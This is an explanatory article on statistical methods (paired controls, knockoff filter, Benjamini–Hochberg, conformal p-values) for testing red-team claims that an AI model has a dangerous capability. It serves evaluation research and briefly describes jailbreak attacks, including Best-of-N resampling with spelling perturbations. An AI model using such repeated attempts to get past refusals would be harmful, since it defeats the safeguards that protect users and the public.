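# Testing claims of dangerous AI capability drawn from many red-team prompts: paired controls, exchangeability and false discoveries

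## How trying many prompts can produce a false claim of capability

Red-teaming an AI model means deliberately attacking it to learn what harm it could do. AI companies red-team their models before release, and government institutes and outside researchers do the same. The US standards agency NIST, in its glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming*, defines it as a "structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". Many people use the word more loosely, and *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean*, from the Georgetown University policy research group CSET, objects that it now stands for AI testing of every kind.

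In one common form of red-teaming, a team looks for a particular dangerous capability, such as breaking into a computer network or troubleshooting the growth of a pathogen, by trying a large number of prompts. Each prompt or scripted task is a probe, and the whole effort is a campaign. A grader, which may be a person, a program that searches for certain phrases, or another language model, marks each response as a success or a failure. If there are some successes, the team may make a capability claim, which is a statement that the model can do the dangerous thing. Such a claim can delay a release or change the safeguards around a model, so it matters whether the successes behind it are real.

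The number of prompts the team tried also matters. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift in red-teaming from collecting examples of bad behavior toward reporting numbers, above all the attack success rate, the fraction of attacks that the grader marks as successful. Any count of successful attacks includes some that the grader marked by mistake, and the number of these mistakes grows with the number of attempts.

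### Two hundred probes and an imperfect grader

Suppose a red team writes 200 probes for a dangerous task that the model cannot do, runs each probe once, and uses a grader that wrongly passes 2 percent of failed responses. Every probe is then a null probe, meaning that it has no real effect and can succeed only by chance or through a grading error. The grader will still pass about four responses, since 200 × 0.02 = 4. If its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success is 1 − 0.98^200, or about 98 percent, and about one campaign in twenty would produce eight or more. A report that printed only the passing transcripts would make it look as though the model could do the task.

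The numbers in this example are modest. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) found that the usual sets of harmful prompts hold between 100 and 500 items. Some graders err more often than the 2 percent assumed here. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes a red-team program that reported many successful jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to comply with a request it should refuse. When the authors read the responses, they found that most were refusals that repeated the harmful phrase, which the scoring program had matched. They put the false-positive rate of such pattern-matching scorers at roughly 30 percent on harmless replies from modern models. At that rate, 200 failed probes would yield about 60 false successes.

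Schwinn and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, had people label 6,642 responses that an automatic grader had flagged as harmful. The labelers rated 5,205 of them (78 percent) harmless, though the paper prints its two percentages the wrong way round. The responses came from four open-weight models with at most 32 billion parameters, so the figure may not apply to larger systems. For these four models, it probably understates the share of flagged responses that don't show a dangerous capability, because the labelers counted a response as harmful if the model complied, even if its instructions would have failed in practice.

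Best-of-N, one of the attacks in that study, makes up to 10,000 attempts on a single request, with small random changes to the spelling, and keeps the response that a grader scores as most harmful. Each attempt is another chance for a grading error. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate of the attacks before Schwinn and colleagues corrected for false positives, and the lowest afterwards. Beyer and colleagues criticize many-trial attacks in general for the same reason, and ask anyone who reports them to account for the grader's false-positive rate.

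A share of 78 percent false successes is compatible with a grader that errs on very few failures. The first figure is a share of the passes, and the second would be a share of the failed responses. *Agentic Security* connects the two through Bayes' rule. If a fraction π of all attempts really succeed, and the grader passes a fraction η of the real successes and a fraction φ of the failures, then the share of passes that are real is

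πη / (πη + (1 − π)φ).

If two of the 200 probes in the running example really work, and the grader catches 90 percent of real successes, it passes 1.8 real successes and 3.96 failures on average. This means 31 percent of the passes are real, even though the grader passes only one in fifty failed responses.

### Error rates for one test and for many

A null hypothesis is usually that there is no effect; for a single probe, it is that the probe does not elicit the capability. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed, if the null hypothesis and the other assumptions hold. In the running example, a probe that runs once and passes has a p-value of 0.02, because a probe that does not elicit the capability still passes 2 percent of the time. That is below 0.05, the conventional threshold for statistical significance.

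*The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016), from the American Statistical Association, warns against reading a p-value as the probability that the null hypothesis is true. In the running example, an incapable model still passes about four probes, each with a p-value of 0.02, and every one of those passes is a false success. The statement also asks researchers to disclose how many hypotheses they explored, because readers can't interpret selected p-values without that number. Four passes are much stronger evidence of capability if the researchers ran four probes than if they ran 200.

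Two measures of error are common for a whole set of tests. The familywise error rate is the probability of reporting at least one false finding. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected share of reported findings that are false. If R findings are reported and V of them are false, the FDR is the expected value of V/R, with the ratio set to zero when R is zero. *Controlling the False Discovery Rate* (Benjamini and Hochberg, 1995) introduced the FDR as a target for control.

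The familywise error rate and the FDR are equal when every null hypothesis is true, because any finding is then false and the ratio of false findings to all findings is 1. If the red team in the example reports every pass from an incapable model, both rates are 98 percent. If two of the 200 probes work, the familywise error rate stays at 98 percent but the FDR falls to about 65 percent.

A red team should choose which error rate to control based on what it will do with the findings. Benjamini and Hochberg argue that controlling the familywise rate matters when one false finding would make the overall conclusion wrong, but is needlessly strict when the conclusion would hold despite a few errors. A developer who wants a list of weak points to repair can tolerate some false entries, but a public statement that a model can help to build a weapon may rest on a single probe, so one false finding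 could make it wrong.

The simplest way to limit the familywise error rate is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. For 200 probes the threshold becomes 0.05/200 = 0.00025. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, so the probability of at least one false positive is at most 200 × 0.00025 = 0.05. This bound holds however the tests depend on one another.

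At this threshold, a single pass (p = 0.02) is not significant, and neither are two passes in two runs (p = 0.02² = 0.0004). Suppose that the team runs each probe ten times and that the grader's errors are independent from run to run. This assumption is generous, because a response style that triggers one false pass may well trigger another. Two passes out of ten would be significant without the correction, but a probe needs four with it. A probe that passes on 20 percent of its runs has a 62 percent chance of two or more passes, but only a 12 percent chance of four or more. For such a probe, the correction therefore cuts the test's power, its chance of detecting a real effect, to about a fifth of what it would be without correction.

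Shalizi (2024), in *Multiple Testing, Multiple Comparisons*, gives two reasons for this strictness. The correction adds up the chances of error as if no two false positives could occur together, and it counts even one false positive as a failure. The first reason makes little difference if the 200 tests are independent, because two rare errors seldom coincide. The exact threshold would then be 0.000256 instead of 0.00025. The threshold could be much looser only if the tests tended to produce false positives together.

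Other fields have the same problem. Benjamini and Hochberg discuss a heart-attack trial in which researchers made 15 comparisons of cardiac and other events and reported a drop in deaths, with a p-value of 0.0095. This was not significant under the Bonferroni correction, which sets a threshold of 0.0033 for 15 tests. Researchers also use corrections of this kind in AI evaluation. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) compares eleven strategies for handling p-values from many comparisons, in experiments with up to 20 models, prompts or agents. Those experiments aim to find the best-performing model, prompt or agent, whereas a red team usually wants to know whether a capability exists at all.

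### Three claims with three null hypotheses

A red team with some passing probes might say any of three things, and people easily slide from one to another.

A team may claim that a particular probe works better than its control. The control gives an estimate of the score to expect without the capability. It can be a different prompt matched to the probe, or the probe itself run on a reference model. Each probe has its own null hypothesis, which is that it has no advantage over its control. A team that tests 200 pairs and names the winners therefore has to correct for 200 tests, by controlling either the familywise error rate or the false discovery rate (FDR).

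**The model can do the task under some probe.** This claim has a single null hypothesis for the whole campaign, that none of the probes works. The team can reject it without knowing which probe is responsible. In the running example, with one run per probe, eight or more passes would occur 4.9 percent of the time if no probe worked. Eight passes would therefore be significant evidence that at least one did, even though no individual probe came near the Bonferroni threshold.

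A single pass among many probes is little evidence that a model is capable. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives a reproduced success a likelihood ratio of 1/ε, where ε is the procedure's chance of a false positive. This ratio is the factor by which the success multiplies the odds that the model is capable. For a pass on one probe that the team picked in advance, the ratio is 1/0.02, or 50. But if the procedure is to try 200 probes and report any pass, ε is 0.98 and the odds barely move. A campaign with no successes is weak evidence that the model is incapable because, as Kaur points out, a model that can do the task only under some rare prompt would very probably produce no successes either.

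A team may claim that **the model succeeds at more than a stated rate**. The null hypothesis is then that the true rate, over some defined set of prompts, is at or below the stated one. If the team fixes the prompts and the rate beforehand, this is one test, and the number of prompts is its sample size. The team still needs to correct for grading error. Chouldechova and colleagues show that the expected measured rate is the true success rate times the grader's hit rate, plus the true failure rate times the grader's false-positive rate. With a true success rate of 5 percent, a hit rate of 90 percent and a false-positive rate of 2 percent, the expected measured rate is 6.4 percent. Thirteen passes out of 200 are therefore about what a 5 percent rate produces, and are not evidence of a higher one. If the team instead reports the rate of its best probe, chosen from 200, it again has a multiple-testing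 problem.

Anyone who reports a success rate also has to define what counts as one attempt. If a prompt succeeds on 1 percent of its runs, the chance of at least one success in 392 runs is 98 percent. Chouldechova and colleagues used 392 because a published comparison had scored one jailbreak method on the best of 392 responses and its rival on a single response. They also sent unaltered harmful prompts to the model Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, at a setting that makes its output more random, and got at least one success on 83 percent of the prompts. In an earlier study with a somewhat different grader, the best of 17 jailbreak methods had reached 88 percent. Much of the apparent success of jailbreak methods may come from repeated attempts.

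### Exchangeability and the shuffled deck

The calculations above all assume a grader error rate of 2 percent, but a red team seldom knows the rate that precisely. If the true rate were 4 percent, an incapable model would produce eight passes on average, so the eight that looked significant would be an ordinary result. Controls can avoid this problem because they go through the same grader in the same campaign and also produce false successes. The comparison is fair only if a null probe and its control are exchangeable.

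Quantities are exchangeable if changing their order does not change their joint probability distribution. For example, the cards in a well-shuffled deck are exchangeable because every order is equally likely. The fifth card is as likely to be an ace as the first. Exchangeable quantities don't have to be independent. If the first card is an ace, the second is less likely to be one. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) lists drawing without replacement, such as dealing cards from a deck, among the standard cases of exchangeability.

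If a probe and its control are exchangeable, swapping their labels doesn't change the odds, so each is equally likely to score higher, ties aside, like two cards dealt from a shuffled deck. But if the prompts differ in a way that favors the probe, it will tend to score higher even when the model lacks the capability. For example, a strangely worded probe may draw strange responses, and a grader may pass those more often than replies to a plain control.

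When the symmetry holds, null probes should lose to their controls about as often as they beat them. The knockoff filter, a statistical selection rule, therefore estimates the number of false successes in a campaign from the number of pairs in which the control beats the probe. Applying it to red-team claims is a worked construction with no known published precedent. A more familiar method is to compute a p-value for every probe and retest those that pass on fresh data. A team can also treat the campaign as a sequence of bets against the null hypothesis and choose each probe based on earlier results. The running winnings, called an e-process, measure the evidence. Another view is that one success is enough to show a capability, however many prompts failed before it, provided that somebody has verified that the model really did the task.

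## The case for paired controls: how counting the controls that win bounds false discoveries

The knockoff filter began as a way to choose variables in regression, where a researcher has one outcome and many candidate explanations. Barber and Candès (2015), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate via Knockoffs*, used it to look for mutations that make HIV resistant to drugs, with two to three hundred candidates for each class of drugs. If a researcher keeps every mutation that seems related to resistance, some will be on the list by chance.

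Barber and Candès pair each variable with an artificial one, called a knockoff. The knockoff has the same correlations with the other variables as the original, but the researcher builds it without looking at the outcome, so it has no real effect. The researcher then scores the importance of both in the same analysis. An original with a real effect will usually score higher than its knockoff, while an original without one is equally likely to score higher or lower. The number of knockoffs that score higher than their originals is therefore a rough estimate of how many originals scored higher by luck.

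This works only if the twin is a close copy. Barber and Candès also tried a cruder control, which shuffles each variable's values among the observations. In a simulation with a target FDR of 20 percent, the knockoffs gave an actual FDR of 12 percent and the shuffled copies gave 46 percent. The variables in that simulation were correlated, so those without an effect looked important because they resembled those with one. Shuffling destroyed this resemblance in the copies, so they seldom won, and counting their wins greatly understated the number of false findings.

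A red team can use the same counting method as regression knockoffs, but it can't construct its controls the same way. Regression knockoffs require no new data and have properties guaranteed by a formula, whereas a red team has to do extra runs for its controls and has no formula to guarantee that they are a fair match.

*Clipper* (Ge, Chen and colleagues, 2021) is a closer precedent, from biology. It compares measurements of thousands of features, such as genes or stretches of DNA, under an experimental condition and a background condition, then applies Barber and Candès's counting rule to the differences. In a red-team campaign, the probe corresponds to the experimental condition and the control to the background.

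### The swap condition

Suppose that a team has m probes, each with its own control. Probe i gets a score Zᵢ and its control gets a score Z̃ᵢ, with higher scores for more apparent success. A simple score is the fraction of ten responses that the grader passes. The difference

Wᵢ = Zᵢ − Z̃ᵢ

is positive if the probe wins and negative if the control wins. Its size, |Wᵢ|, is the margin.

The method needs one assumption, pairwise exchangeability. Let A be any set of null probes, and let swap(A) be the operation that exchanges Zᵢ and Z̃ᵢ for every probe i in A and leaves all other scores where they are. The scores are pairwise exchangeable if, for every such A,

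(Z₁, …, Zₘ, Z̃₁, …, Z̃ₘ) after swap(A) has the same joint distribution as (Z₁, …, Zₘ, Z̃₁, …, Z̃ₘ).

If there are three probes and the second and third are null, this condition implies, among other things, that (Z₁, Z̃₂, Z̃₃, Z̃₁, Z₂, Z₃) has the same distribution as (Z₁, Z₂, Z₃, Z̃₁, Z̃₂, Z̃₃). Barber, Candès and Samworth (2019) state the condition for regression variables in *Robust inference with knockoffs*, and Zhao and Sun (2025) state it directly for scores in *A Conformalized Empirical Bayes Method for Multiple Testing with Side Information*.

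The condition can be checked one null pair at a time, as long as each check takes all the other scores into account, because swapping the scores within several pairs is the same as swapping them one pair after another. Suppose someone sees all 2m scores but doesn't know which score in one null pair came from the probe. If the condition holds, that person can do no better than guess.

Pairwise exchangeability requires more than an even chance of winning for each null probe. A fault could make every null probe beat its control in half of all campaigns and lose to it in the other half. Each probe would then have an even chance of winning, but all the pairs would go the same way in any one campaign. Swapping the two scores in a single pair would produce a mixed result that never occurs, so the scores would not be pairwise exchangeable.

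The probes can differ from one another. A probe about network intrusion may have much noisier scores than one about cell culture, provided that each matches its own control. Some other methods need joint exchangeability, a stronger condition that would rule out such differences between null probes.

### Why the signs of null pairs are fair coin flips

If a probe and its control swap scores, W changes sign and the margin stays the same, because Z̃ − Z = −(Z − Z̃). Flipping the signs of the differences in any set of null pairs is therefore equivalent to swapping the scores in those pairs. Under pairwise exchangeability, such a swap doesn't change the joint distribution of the scores, so the differences have the same joint distribution after the flips as before.

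Since this is true for every set of null pairs, the 2ⁿ possible patterns of signs among n null pairs with nonzero margins are equally likely, whatever the margins are and whatever happens in the other pairs. The signs therefore behave like n independent flips of a fair coin.

For example, suppose two null pairs have margins of 0.4 and 0.1. Their differences are (0.4, 0.1), (0.4, −0.1), (−0.4, 0.1) or (−0.4, −0.1), each with probability 1/4. A null probe that beats its control by 0.4 was just as likely to lose by 0.4. A team can therefore look only at pairs with large margins, and the null probes among them will still be as likely to lose to their controls as to beat them.

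Pairs with a difference of exactly zero have no sign. They drop out of the analysis, and the team never reports them.

### The selection rule and an example

For any threshold t, let R(t) be the number of probes that beat their control by at least t, and N(t) the number of controls that beat their probe by at least t. A null probe is as likely to win by at least t as to lose by at least t, so N(t) estimates how many of the R(t) winning probes are null. This estimate tends to be slightly too high because N(t) also counts pairs in which the probe has a real effect but happened to lose.

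The team chooses a target q for the FDR and takes the smallest t for which

(1 + N(t)) / max(1, R(t)) ≤ q.

The threshold t can only be a nonzero margin that occurs in the data. The rule reports every probe with W ≥ t, or none if no threshold qualifies. Barber and Candès call this version knockoff+, after the 1 in the numerator.

In a fictitious example, a team has 200 pairs, runs each prompt ten times, and wants an FDR of at most 10 percent, so q = 0.1. Each prompt's score is the fraction of its ten responses that pass.

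| Threshold t | Probes that win by at least t | Controls that win by at least t | (1 + control wins) / probe wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 34 | 5 | 0.18 |
| 0.4 | 26 | 2 | 0.115 |
| 0.5 | 21 | 1 | 0.095 |
| 0.6 | 15 | 0 | 0.067 |

Assume the ratio is also above 0.1 at thresholds of 0.1 and 0.2. The smallest threshold that qualifies is then 0.5, and the team reports 21 probes. A threshold of 0.6 would also qualify but would give a shorter list.

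The result can depend on a single pair. If one more control had won by exactly 0.5, the ratio at that threshold would have been 3/21, or 0.14. The team would have had to raise the threshold to 0.6 and report only 15 probes.

A grader that wrongly passes 2 percent of failed responses, with independent errors, would be very unlikely to produce these counts. With that grader, fewer than one in a thousand prompts with no real effect would pass three or more of their ten runs, so five controls would almost never win by 0.3 or more. A grader whose errors cluster could produce these counts, for instance one that wrongly passes nearly every response written in a certain style. The method allows for clustered errors because each pair contributes only one coin flip, so a prompt's ten runs don't have to be independent.

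The added 1 matters most when there are few findings. Suppose all probes are null and the margins are all different. In half of all campaigns, the probe wins the pair with the largest margin. With the threshold set at that margin, R = 1 and N = 0, so without the added 1 the ratio is zero and the team reports a finding. The team would therefore report a false finding for an incapable model at least half the time, whatever the value of q.

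Barber and Candès prove that, without the 1, the rule bounds only a modified error rate, the expected value of V/(R + 1/q), where V is the number of false findings. The added 1/q matters little when the list of findings is long but a lot when it is short. In one of their simulations with strongly correlated variables, where the method typically made fewer than five discoveries, the version without the 1 had an FDR of 27 percent against a target of 20 percent.

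### Proof that the false discovery rate is at most q

The proof follows Barber and Candès. Hemerik (2026) gives a shorter textbook version in *Multiple Testing*. Let V⁺(t) be the number of null pairs with W ≥ t, and V⁻(t) the number with W ≤ −t. The team can't compute these numbers because it doesn't know which probes are null, but the proof can still use them.

Let T be the threshold that the team ends up with. The share of its findings that are false is V⁺(T) / max(1, R(T)). Multiplying and dividing by 1 + N(T) gives

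V⁺(T) / max(1, R(T)) = [(1 + N(T)) / max(1, R(T))] × [V⁺(T) / (1 + N(T))].

The first bracket is at most q, because that is how the team chose T. In the second bracket, N(T) includes all the controls that won by at least T, so it is at least as large as V⁻(T), which includes only those in null pairs. Therefore

share of false findings ≤ q × V⁺(T) / (1 + V⁻(T)).

The FDR is the expected value of the left-hand side. It remains to show that V⁺(T) / (1 + V⁻(T)) has an expected value of at most 1.

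**A threshold fixed in advance.** Suppose that n null pairs have margins of at least t. V⁺ is then the number of heads in n flips of a fair coin, and V⁻ is the number of tails, n − V⁺. If C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, the chance of k heads is C(n, k) × 2⁻ⁿ. The expected value is therefore the sum, for k from 1 to n, of

k / (n − k + 1) × C(n, k) × 2⁻ⁿ.

Writing out the factorials shows that k / (n − k + 1) × C(n, k) = C(n, k − 1). The sum is therefore C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, n − 1), multiplied by 2⁻ⁿ. If C(n, n), which is 1, were also in the sum, the total before multiplying would be 2ⁿ. Without it the total is 2ⁿ − 1, so

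E[V⁺ / (1 + V⁻)] = 1 − 2⁻ⁿ.

This is less than 1. With two null pairs, for example, the ratio is 0 for no heads, 1/2 for one head and 2 for two heads. The probabilities are 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, so the average is 3/4.

The bound on false discoveries holds even though the team picks T after looking at the scores and might pick a value where the ratio happens to be high. The argument uses an imaginary observer who starts with all the pairs and raises the threshold step by step, dropping the pair with the smallest margin each time. The observer knows all the margins, which pairs are null, and the signs of the other pairs. For the null pairs that remain, the observer knows how many are heads and how many are tails, but not which are which.

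Suppose that a heads and b tails remain among the null pairs, so that the ratio is a / (1 + b). The next null pair to drop out is a head with probability a / (a + b) and a tail with probability b / (a + b), because the signs have nothing to do with the margins. If there is at least one tail, the expected ratio after the drop is

a / (a + b) × (a − 1) / (1 + b) + b / (a + b) × a / b = a / (1 + b),

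which is the same as before. With three heads and one tail, for instance, the ratio is 1.5. It falls to 1 with probability 3/4 and rises to 3 with probability 1/4, so it is still 1.5 on average. If there are no tails, the next null pair must be a head, and the ratio falls from a to a − 1.

The ratio therefore never rises on average, which makes it a supermartingale. *Communication-Efficient False Discovery Rate Control via Knockoff Aggregation* (2015) states this step as a separate lemma. The selection rule depends only on the total numbers of probe wins and control wins, so the observer can tell at each threshold whether the rule is satisfied. The rule stops at the first threshold that qualifies, without using the individual signs of the remaining null pairs.

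By the optional stopping theorem, a nonnegative supermartingale that stops in this way has an expected value no higher than at the start. The expected ratio at the start, when all n null pairs with nonzero margins were present, was 1 − 2⁻ⁿ. So the expected ratio at T is at most 1, and the FDR is at most q. If no threshold qualifies, the team reports nothing and the share of false findings is zero.

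If each prompt is run only ten times, many pairs will have the same margin. The proof still works if the observer drops tied pairs one at a time but checks the rule only after dropping the whole tied group.

Barber and colleagues also prove the result, without supermartingales, by leaving out one pair at a time. Zhao and Sun prove it with e-values, which are nonnegative measures of evidence with a bounded expected value under the null hypothesis. All of these proofs hold for any number of probes, without a large-sample approximation.

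### Why the team must find at least 1/q probes

The numerator in the selection rule is at least 1, so the ratio can be q or less only if at least 1/q probes win by the required margin. An FDR of 10 percent requires at least 10 such probes and an FDR of 5 percent requires at least 20, so the rule can never support a claim that rests on one prompt.

Even if a probe passes all ten runs and its control passes none, the pair goes near the top of the ranking but still counts as only one coin flip. Barber and Candès describe each comparison as a one-bit p-value, which is 1/2 if the original wins and 1 if the knockoff wins. The method assumes nothing about how large a difference can arise by chance, so it can't treat a large difference as improbable. Barber and Candès suggest that using several knockoffs for each variable might reduce this loss of information.

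The requirement is a serious weakness when only a few probes work. Suppose three of the 200 probes have a real effect and beat their controls by the three widest margins, while the other 197 are null. With q = 0.1, the team will almost never report anything unless probes also win all of the next seven pairs, which has a chance of 1/2⁷, or 1 in 128. In more than 99 percent of such campaigns, the team reports none of the three working probes.

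In the rare campaign that reports findings, at least seven of them are false, usually about 70 percent of the list. The theorem still holds because the FDR is the average false share over all campaigns, counting those without findings as zero. Here that average is only about half of one percent. An FDR of 10 percent therefore doesn't guarantee that nine of the ten probes on a list are real.

### A cheaper test of whether any probe works

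The selection rule also gives a test of the single null hypothesis that no probe works. If every probe is null, the FDR equals the probability of reporting anything, which the theorem limits to q. The team with 21 findings can therefore reject "no probe works" at the 10 percent level. The same argument applies to every method that controls the FDR, and Hemerik sets this general version as an exercise.

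In this situation the rule is much stricter than it needs to be. With q = 0.1 and only null probes, the team will almost never report anything unless the ten largest differences are all positive. The chance of that is 1/1,024, or about 0.1 percent, when the target allows 10 percent. Barber and Candès likewise found in simulations that the FDR fell far below its target when the real effects were too weak to detect.

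A team that only wants to know whether any probe works can use a sign test instead. The team takes the five pairs with the largest differences in either direction, breaking ties at random, and checks whether the probe won all five. If no probe works, the chance of this is 1/2⁵ = 1/32, or about 3 percent, so five wins are enough to reject the null hypothesis at the conventional 5 percent level. In the campaign with three working probes, the test succeeds if the probe also wins the next two pairs, which has a 1 in 4 chance.

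The team has to choose the number five before it sees the results, because trying five, then six, then some other number would give it more than one chance to succeed by luck. It can choose a more forgiving test in advance, such as requiring at least nine wins among the ten largest differences. The chance of getting that many wins under the null hypothesis is 11/1,024, or about 1 percent.

The sign test doesn't identify which probes work, but a related method limits the number of false findings on a list. *Familywise Error Rate Control via Knockoffs* (2015) describes a procedure in which the researcher goes down the ranking from the largest margin and stops once the control has won a chosen number of times. If a red team stops at the first control that wins, the number of null probes it has collected is at most the number of heads before the first tail in a series of coin flips. The chance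 of collecting five or more null probes is then at most 1/32.

In the fictitious example, the 15 probes with margins of at least 0.6 all come before the first control win. If the team had chosen this method from the start, it could say with about 97 percent confidence that at most four of the 15 are null and at least 11 have a real advantage over their controls. A team that expects more noise can decide to stop at the fourth control win instead, which keeps the chance of ten or more false findings below 5 percent.

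### What a team does not need to know

The main argument for paired controls is that a team can use them without knowing how often its grader is wrong. If the grader makes more errors than the team expected, there will be more control wins as well as more false successes.

Suppose an incapable model answers 200 probes and their controls once each, and the grader passes 30 percent of failed responses, like the pattern-matching scorers in *Agentic Security*. Only the probe will pass in about 42 pairs (200 × 0.3 × 0.7), and only the control will pass in about 42 others. The ratio in the selection rule is then close to 1, so the team correctly reports nothing.

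Grading errors don't favor the probes, but they add noise that makes real effects harder to find. Suppose that 20 of the 200 probes work every time, while their controls pass 30 percent of the time because of grading errors. With one run per prompt, about 52 probes and 38 controls would win, and the team would still report nothing. With ten runs per prompt, about 17 of the 20 working probes would beat their controls' pass rates by at least 0.6, and on average fewer than one null probe would do so. The team could then expect to find most of the working probes, but it would need 4,000 responses for the 200 pairs.

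The team can also choose almost any score. Barber and colleagues allow it to be arbitrarily complicated, as long as swapping an original and its control swaps their scores. A red team could use a grader's rating from 1 to 10, the number of steps the model completed in a scripted task, or the output of a trained classifier. W can also take forms other than a simple difference. Barber and Candès use the larger of the two scores, with a plus sign if the original wins and a minus sign if the knockoff wins, which gives a high rank to pairs in which at least one side scored well. A poor choice of score makes real effects harder to find, but it doesn't raise the FDR above q.

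A team can even adjust the scoring to data from the campaign itself. Zhao and Sun show that this preserves pairwise exchangeability if the underlying data are exchangeable and swapping a test case with its control never changes the scoring function. In practice, a red team can have someone develop the scoring method from all the responses without knowing which came from probes and which from controls.

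*Null-free False Discovery Rate Control Using Decoy Permutations* (2018) makes a similar case for not modeling the scores. Its method creates decoy scores by randomly reassigning samples between two groups, and the score can be any measure of how much the groups differ. Its proof of FDR control assumes that the scores of different tests are independent.

### Experience in biology and recent extensions

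Biologists have long used a version of this method to identify protein fragments called peptides, which are short chains of amino acids. They compare each measured spectrum with a database that contains both real peptides and decoys, which are shuffled or reversed sequences. They then use the number of decoys among the best matches to estimate how many of the matches to real peptides are false. According to *Fudging the volcano-plot without dredging the data*, the most convincing theoretical support for this practice is the knockoff filter, which appeared a decade later.

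Long use has also shown how the method can go wrong. *Assessment of false discovery rate control in tandem mass spectrometry analysis* notes that the basic procedure provably controls the FDR under reasonable assumptions, but that many laboratories use variants that may not. Many train a classifier to re-rank the matches, for example, which can compromise the guarantee. A red team that changes its scoring after seeing which responses came from probes would run a similar risk.

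Ge and colleagues' results are more relevant to probes and controls, because their study also compares repeated measurements under two conditions. In their simulations, *Clipper* kept the FDR below its target with as few as one measurement per condition. Methods based on p-values often failed to do so when they assumed the wrong distribution for the data. With ten measurements per condition, as in the example above, some p-value methods that assume no particular distribution also controlled the FDR, but they found fewer of the real effects.

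*Clipper* assumes that measurement errors are independent across features and repetitions, and that for a feature without a real effect they have the same distribution under both conditions. It still performed well in simulations with correlated features. But the simulated background was a fair control by design, so these results show how well the counting works when the controls are good, not whether a red team's controls are good.

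Several recent methods keep the pairwise condition and try to find more real effects by using additional information about the tests. *False Discovery Rate Control For Structured Multiple Testing* (Zhao and Sun, 2023) considers data in which real effects cluster, for example at neighboring positions on a genome. A high score is then more convincing if its neighbors are also high. The method takes the neighbors into account and still controls the FDR, because each null score remains exchangeable with its own control.

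*Structure-Adaptive Conformal Inference for Large-Scale Out-of-Distribution Testing* (Sun, Sun and Zhao, 2026) applies the same idea to detecting unusual cases, such as network attacks concentrated at certain hours. The method gives more weight to groups where unusual cases seem common, using weights learned from the test data. These weights must not change if a test case and its control trade places. A red team could use such weights if it expected the working probes to be concentrated in one type of attack, such as role-play. It would give a probe and its control the same weight, so the two would still be equally likely to win in a null pair.

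Tian, Zhao and Sun (2025), in *Conformalized Multiple Testing under Unknown Null Distribution with Symmetric Errors*, build the control score from the measurements themselves. To compare two conditions, they split the measurements in half and calculate the difference between the conditions in each half. The test score is the sum of the two differences, and the control score is the first difference minus the second. A real effect adds up in the sum but cancels in the subtraction. Without a real effect, the two scores are exchangeable if the measurement errors are symmetric around zero.

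Tian and colleagues' method allows errors to be more spread out under one condition than the other, so a probe could have noisier scores than its control. But the method requires errors to be symmetric, which suits continuous ratings better than pass-or-fail grades. If a grader wrongly passes 2 percent of failed responses, nearly all its scores for them are slightly below their average and a few are far above it. The method also assumes that a null probe and its control have the same average score, so it doesn't help if the grader is more lenient toward responses to probes.

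## The case for ordinary p-values and a fresh test of the survivors

A red team may not need matched controls if it can calculate a valid p-value for every probe. It can then apply a standard correction for the number of probes and retest the ones that survive on fresh data. A p-value is valid if a null probe gets a value of 0.05 or less at most 5 percent of the time, a value of 0.01 or less at most 1 percent of the time, and so on for every level.

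The main advantage of ordinary p-values is that one strong probe can support a claim by itself, which the knockoff filter doesn't allow. A p-value also reflects how improbable a score is, so ten passes out of ten can count for much more than two.

### The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure

Benjamini and Hochberg proposed a simple way to control the FDR. The team sorts its m p-values from smallest to largest, calls them p₍₁₎ to p₍ₘ₎, and finds the largest rank r for which

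p₍ᵣ₎ ≤ qr / m.

It then reports the r probes with the smallest p-values, or none if no rank qualifies. Suppose a team has ten probes and a target of q = 0.1. The six smallest p-values are:

| Rank r | p-value | Limit qr/m | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.01 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.02 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.034 | 0.03 | No |
| 4 | 0.038 | 0.04 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.090 | 0.05 | No |
| 6 | 0.210 | 0.06 | No |

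If the other four p-values are all above 0.1, the largest rank that qualifies is 4 and the team reports four probes. These include the third probe, even though its p-value is above its limit, because the fourth probe's p-value is within its limit. With a Bonferroni correction at the same level, the threshold would be 0.1/10 = 0.01 and the team would report only two probes.

The limits come from an estimate of the number of false findings. If all ten probes were null, we would expect about 10 × 0.038 = 0.38 of them to have a p-value of 0.038 or less. Four probes did, so the estimated share of false findings is 0.38/4, or 9.5 percent. The knockoff filter estimates the same share by counting the controls that win.

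The procedure controls the FDR if the p-values are independent. It also does so under a form of positive dependence, in which a higher p-value for one null probe never makes high p-values for the others less likely.

The difference from the knockoff filter is large when few probes work. In the earlier campaign with three working probes among 200, the knockoff filter missed all three more than 99 percent of the time. Under Benjamini–Hochberg, the p-value limit for a list of three is 0.1 × 3/200 = 0.0015. If the grader wrongly passes 2 percent of failed responses and its errors are independent, a null probe passes three or more of its ten runs with probability about 0.0009. This is below the limit, so the team could report all three working probes if each passed at least three runs.

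With a true error rate of 4 percent, that probability would be about 0.006, so the p-values would be about seven times too small.

### Conformal p-values

A team that doesn't know its grader's error rate can compare each probe with a pool of prompts that it knows to be null. It might get these by running prompts on a reference model that lacks the capability. It sends the responses through the same grader and ranks the probe's score among the scores in the pool. With n null prompts in the pool, the conformal p-value is

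p = (1 + number of null prompts that score at least as high as the probe) / (n + 1).

If the pool has 99 prompts and four of them score at least as high as the probe, p = (1 + 4)/(1 + 99) = 0.05. The 1 in the numerator stands for the probe itself, so the p-value can never be zero.

If a null probe is exchangeable with the pool, its score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 100 scores, ties aside. So it has a 5 percent chance of being in the top five, as a valid p-value requires. Ties can only make the p-value larger. The argument needs no assumption about how often the grader errs or how the scores are distributed.

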